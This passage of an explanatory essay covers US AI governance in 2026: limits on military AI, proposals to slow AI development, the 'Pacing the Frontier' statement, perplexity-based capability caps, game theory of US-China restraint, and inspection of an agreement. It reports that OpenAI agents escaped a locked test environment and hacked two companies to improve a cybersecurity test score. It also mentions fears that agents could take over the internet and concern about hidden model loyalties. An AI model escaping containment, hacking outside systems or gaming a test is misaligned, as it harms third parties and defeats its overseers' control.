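The reply is convincing for ordinary policy, such as which weapons the country should buy. It is weaker for coups, because elections and courts protect people only while the government obeys them, and a leader attempting a coup has decided not to. A company is less accountable than a government, but it has no army. The danger depends on whether anyone outside the project could stop a coup, and fewer people could if the government both ran the AI and commanded the troops.

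Forethought's proposals would still let the state use AI. They include buying from several suppliers, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and building military AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. The last proposal conflicts with part of the Washington court's reasoning. A model that refuses some orders has a built-in restriction, and the court accepted such restrictions as evidence that Claude might be unreliable. Developers who want military contracts now have a reason to leave such restrictions out.

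Congress could remove much of this conflict by writing the limits into law. The Pentagon asked for permission for all lawful uses, so a ban on fully autonomous killing or mass surveillance would apply without any company having to insist on it. A ban would also cover every supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude.

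## Could the rivals agree to slow down, and would the public accept it?

Congress can limit what American companies and agencies do with AI, but not what Chinese ones do, so a slowdown in both countries would need an agreement between their governments. By December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to slow AI development. The heads of several American AI companies wanted to slow down, but President Trump did not.

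### What the AI companies asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach rattled even Sam Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

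A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to the government because, in their view, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

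The statement had 1,224 signatories by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in the newsletter thezvi. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But in an early count, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatures show that many senior researchers are worried, but not that most employees are.

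Its mild wording made it easy to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, complained that it was "softpedaling". He thought "emerging risks" would make readers think of security breaches, when many signatories had human extinction in mind.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, arguing that companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe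 and have outside evaluators confirm that they had.

His plan begins with those evaluators, who would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. AI companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it can be verified.

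Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that weekend. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone does suit the leading company, which keeps its lead. But Amodei also asked governments to require outside evaluators, which would leave less to the industry's judgement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them.

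### "Whoever wins AI wins"

When reporters asked Trump about Amodei's essay the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

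Trump also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. That is plausible for the danger that China will misuse AI but much less plausible for accidents, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, replied to the executives that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He had a point, because OpenAI had just shown that a company can choose to pause its training. But a company that slows down for long while its competitors continue will lose customers. If the companies slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons.

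Leaders in Congress were more open to the idea but had no concrete plan. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" without losing America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted to slow the pace of development. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely before a serious incident.

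### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that there was no formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts still valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

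Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

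Their clearest agreement was about the use of AI in war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. But he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions", which is much narrower. A drone that selects and kills one soldier without human involvement would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version limits how quickly a country can develop AI.

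At the same time, Washington was trying to widen its lead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

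### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's objection

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The labs would raise the limit over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next step. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

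Such a limit requires a way to measure ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. If it gives the n words that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random guess among eight equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of one quarter, for a perplexity of 4. If the labs set the limit at 5, a developer could build the weaker model freely but would need to prove its safeguards before building the better one.

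Perplexity is attractive because every lab can calculate it on the same text. But on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep building more dangerous models.

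Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the two companies disagree more about which measure to use than about whether one is needed. Each also has a commercial reason to prefer a limit that would hold back its competitor more than itself. If only American labs accept a limit, Chinese labs can use the delay to catch up.

### When mutual restraint is stable

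Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The table illustrates this for the United States and China with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US 6, China 6 | US 1, China 8 |
| **US races** | US 8, China 1 | US 3, China 3 |

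If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China in reverse. So both race and get 3, although both would get 6 if they held back. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each side still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

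Inspection can solve it. Suppose that a country that catches its rival cheating early enough starts racing too, so that both get 3. If the chance of catching a cheat is d, then cheating is worth

3d + 8(1 − d) = 8 − 5d.

This is less than 6 when d is above 40 percent. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations and still deter cheating.

How good they need to be depends on what a country expects to get by racing alone.

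| Value of racing alone | Why a country might expect it | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The winner could lose control of its own AI | None |
| 8 | The winner gets a large but temporary advantage | 40% |
| 20 | The winner gets a decisive strategic advantage | 82% |

The belief that whoever wins AI wins everything makes an agreement harder to keep, because it makes cheating more attractive. Fear of losing control of AI makes cheating less attractive, so Chinese leaders have less to gain by it if they share the fears that the party journal *Qiushi* published in November.

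Even in the top row, where no inspection is needed, each side must expect the other to hold back. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 6p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. In Katzke and Futerman's example the threshold was about 11 percent, because they assumed mutual restraint was five times as good as winning alone. So the trust an agreement needs depends heavily on how much better a shared slowdown would be than a victory.

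The United States and China would need less trust in each other if they slowed down in small steps. If both delay their next large training run by a month and then check that the other has complied, a country whose rival cheats loses about a month. It would lose much more if it had stopped for two years based only on a promise.

### Lead first or agreement first

Some people want the United States to build a large lead before it bargains with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain, and Anthropic, in its May paper, also expected safety talks to go better if the United States was far ahead. They reason that a country falling behind will accept worse terms. For example, if China's payoff from a race drops from 3 to 1, it should accept a deal worth 2.

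This assumes that China cannot catch up, steal the technology or attack before the lead is large enough. It also assumes that China would trust a much stronger United States to keep its side of the deal.

The United States would also have to want a deal. With a large lead, it might expect a benefit of 7 from continuing to race and only 6 from mutual restraint. A lead large enough to make China willing to sign could therefore leave the United States with no reason to sign.

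Others want an agreement first, so that neither country has to rush. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, said on American television that he hoped Chinese developers would see the same dangers and agree to "mutual slowing". This assumes that China fears losing control of AI about as much as losing the race, and that each side would notice cheating in time. If China signed only to catch up, the United States would have given up its lead.

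Amodei combines the two approaches. He would begin with evaluators and limits in democratic countries, without waiting for China, and use chip controls to protect the American lead in the meantime.

The United States leads by only about three months, so it cannot yet bargain from a commanding position. Rough equality could make a fair agreement easier, since neither side would have to accept being far behind. But it also makes cheating more tempting, because a few months of secret work could put the cheating side ahead.

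### What inspectors could see

The easiest things to verify are large and physical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. The most important knowledge about AI is much easier to hide.

| What an agreement might limit | What could reveal a violation | How a country could hide it |
|---|---|---|
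| Advanced chips | Factory output and sales records | Stockpile chips before the count, or smuggle them |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Mix AI work with ordinary cloud computing |
| Large training runs | Thousands of linked chips working for weeks | Split the work between sites, or say the chips are serving customers |
| Better training methods | Little outside the lab | Develop them in small experiments |
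| Copies of model weights | Little, because a copy is only a set of files | Store them on ordinary drives |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Tests, if inspectors get access | Keep the best model away from inspectors |

A limit on chips would also become less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a developer who needs 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model today could train it in the same time with 25,000 next year and about 6,000 the year after. Governments would have to cut the limit by three-quarters every year, and dangerous training runs would become easier to hide. This is a reason to agree early, while dangerous models still need very large data centres.

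Evaluators inside the labs could see methods and unreleased models, which satellites cannot. But China and the United States would each worry that the other's evaluators were spies. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, their inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories, where they could check what came out without learning how to build it. AI labs have no equivalent checkpoint, because they can send a finished model out over a network.

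Evaluators from neither country might be more acceptable, especially if they reported only whether a lab was obeying the limit. Brookings found general agreement at the summer's international meetings that AI needs independent evaluation beyond governments' own safety institutes. No agreement between the two governments yet gives such evaluators access to the leading Chinese and American labs.

Open-weight models are a further problem because no government can take back a model once people around the world have downloaded it. An agreement could restrict only future releases. The new incident channel would not fill these gaps, because each government decides for itself what to report.

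### Two suspicions

Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, has voiced suspicion that slowdown proposals are meant to contain China. The paper has an interest in discrediting American demands, but Chinese readers would understandably find the suspicion believable. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and Washington tightened its chip limits in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

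An agreement that froze China in second place might be worth only 3 to it, not the 6 in the table. China would then gain nothing by signing, since it could get 3 from a race. The United States could offer something in return, such as a share in the benefits of American AI or more chips, though more chips would also help China cheat.

Many Americans suspect that China would break a safety treaty, which is partly why Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea. Chinese buyers have evaded American chip restrictions before, which is a good reason to insist on inspection. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep a treaty it had signed, because those buyers were evading rules that China had never accepted.

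Xi's call for safety coordination doesn't prove that China is serious about safety, since a slowdown would probably hurt the leading country more than the one behind. His call would be more convincing if China delayed a finished model for safety reasons or let outside evaluators into its labs. Beijing could reasonably ask for similar evidence from a US president who publicly opposes global rules.

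### Would Americans accept a deal?

The polls of September 2026 asked what American companies should do about the pace of AI and did not mention China, but they still give a rough minimum for the support a joint slowdown might get. In the CBS News poll, 55 percent wanted American companies to slow down or stop. Most of these people would presumably also accept a slowdown that China joined. Some of the other 45 percent might accept it too, if their main objection was that the United States would fall behind.

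The Politico Poll found no majority for slowing down at the risk of falling behind, which suggests that this objection is common. A joint slowdown would remove much of that risk if China kept its word.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll came closest to asking about limits on both countries. Half of voters preferred restrictions on every country to America racing ahead. But the question described limits that America would impose from a position of strength, so someone could choose that option and still reject a treaty that put American labs under the same inspectors as Chinese ones.

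Republicans' answers depend on the kind of cooperation they have in mind. Most told Fox News that the United States should regulate AI independently. In Engagious's discussions, though, most of the conservative men who worried about an unregulated China supported a binding international agreement. A few discussion groups cannot represent Republican voters, but the two findings are compatible, because a voter may dislike foreigners shaping American rules and still want rules that bind China.

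A question about slowing down "if China does too" would also require people to assume that China complies, which is the hardest part to secure. Suppose 70 percent would accept a slowdown on that condition, but only half of them believe China would keep its promise. Support for an actual agreement could then be as low as 35 percent. A better question would describe the inspections and how likely they are to detect cheating. Pollsters could also give different detection rates to randomly chosen groups to find out how much certainty people want.

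Chinese opinion is less of an obstacle for Beijing because the government does not have to win elections. Most Chinese adults in the 2025 telephone survey wanted to cooperate with the United States when possible, which leaves room for a deal on AI. However, Chinese respondents to the seven-country experiment preferred national rules to international ones.

In the United States, a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and so a good deal of Republican support. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily, and China would know that when deciding how much to give up.
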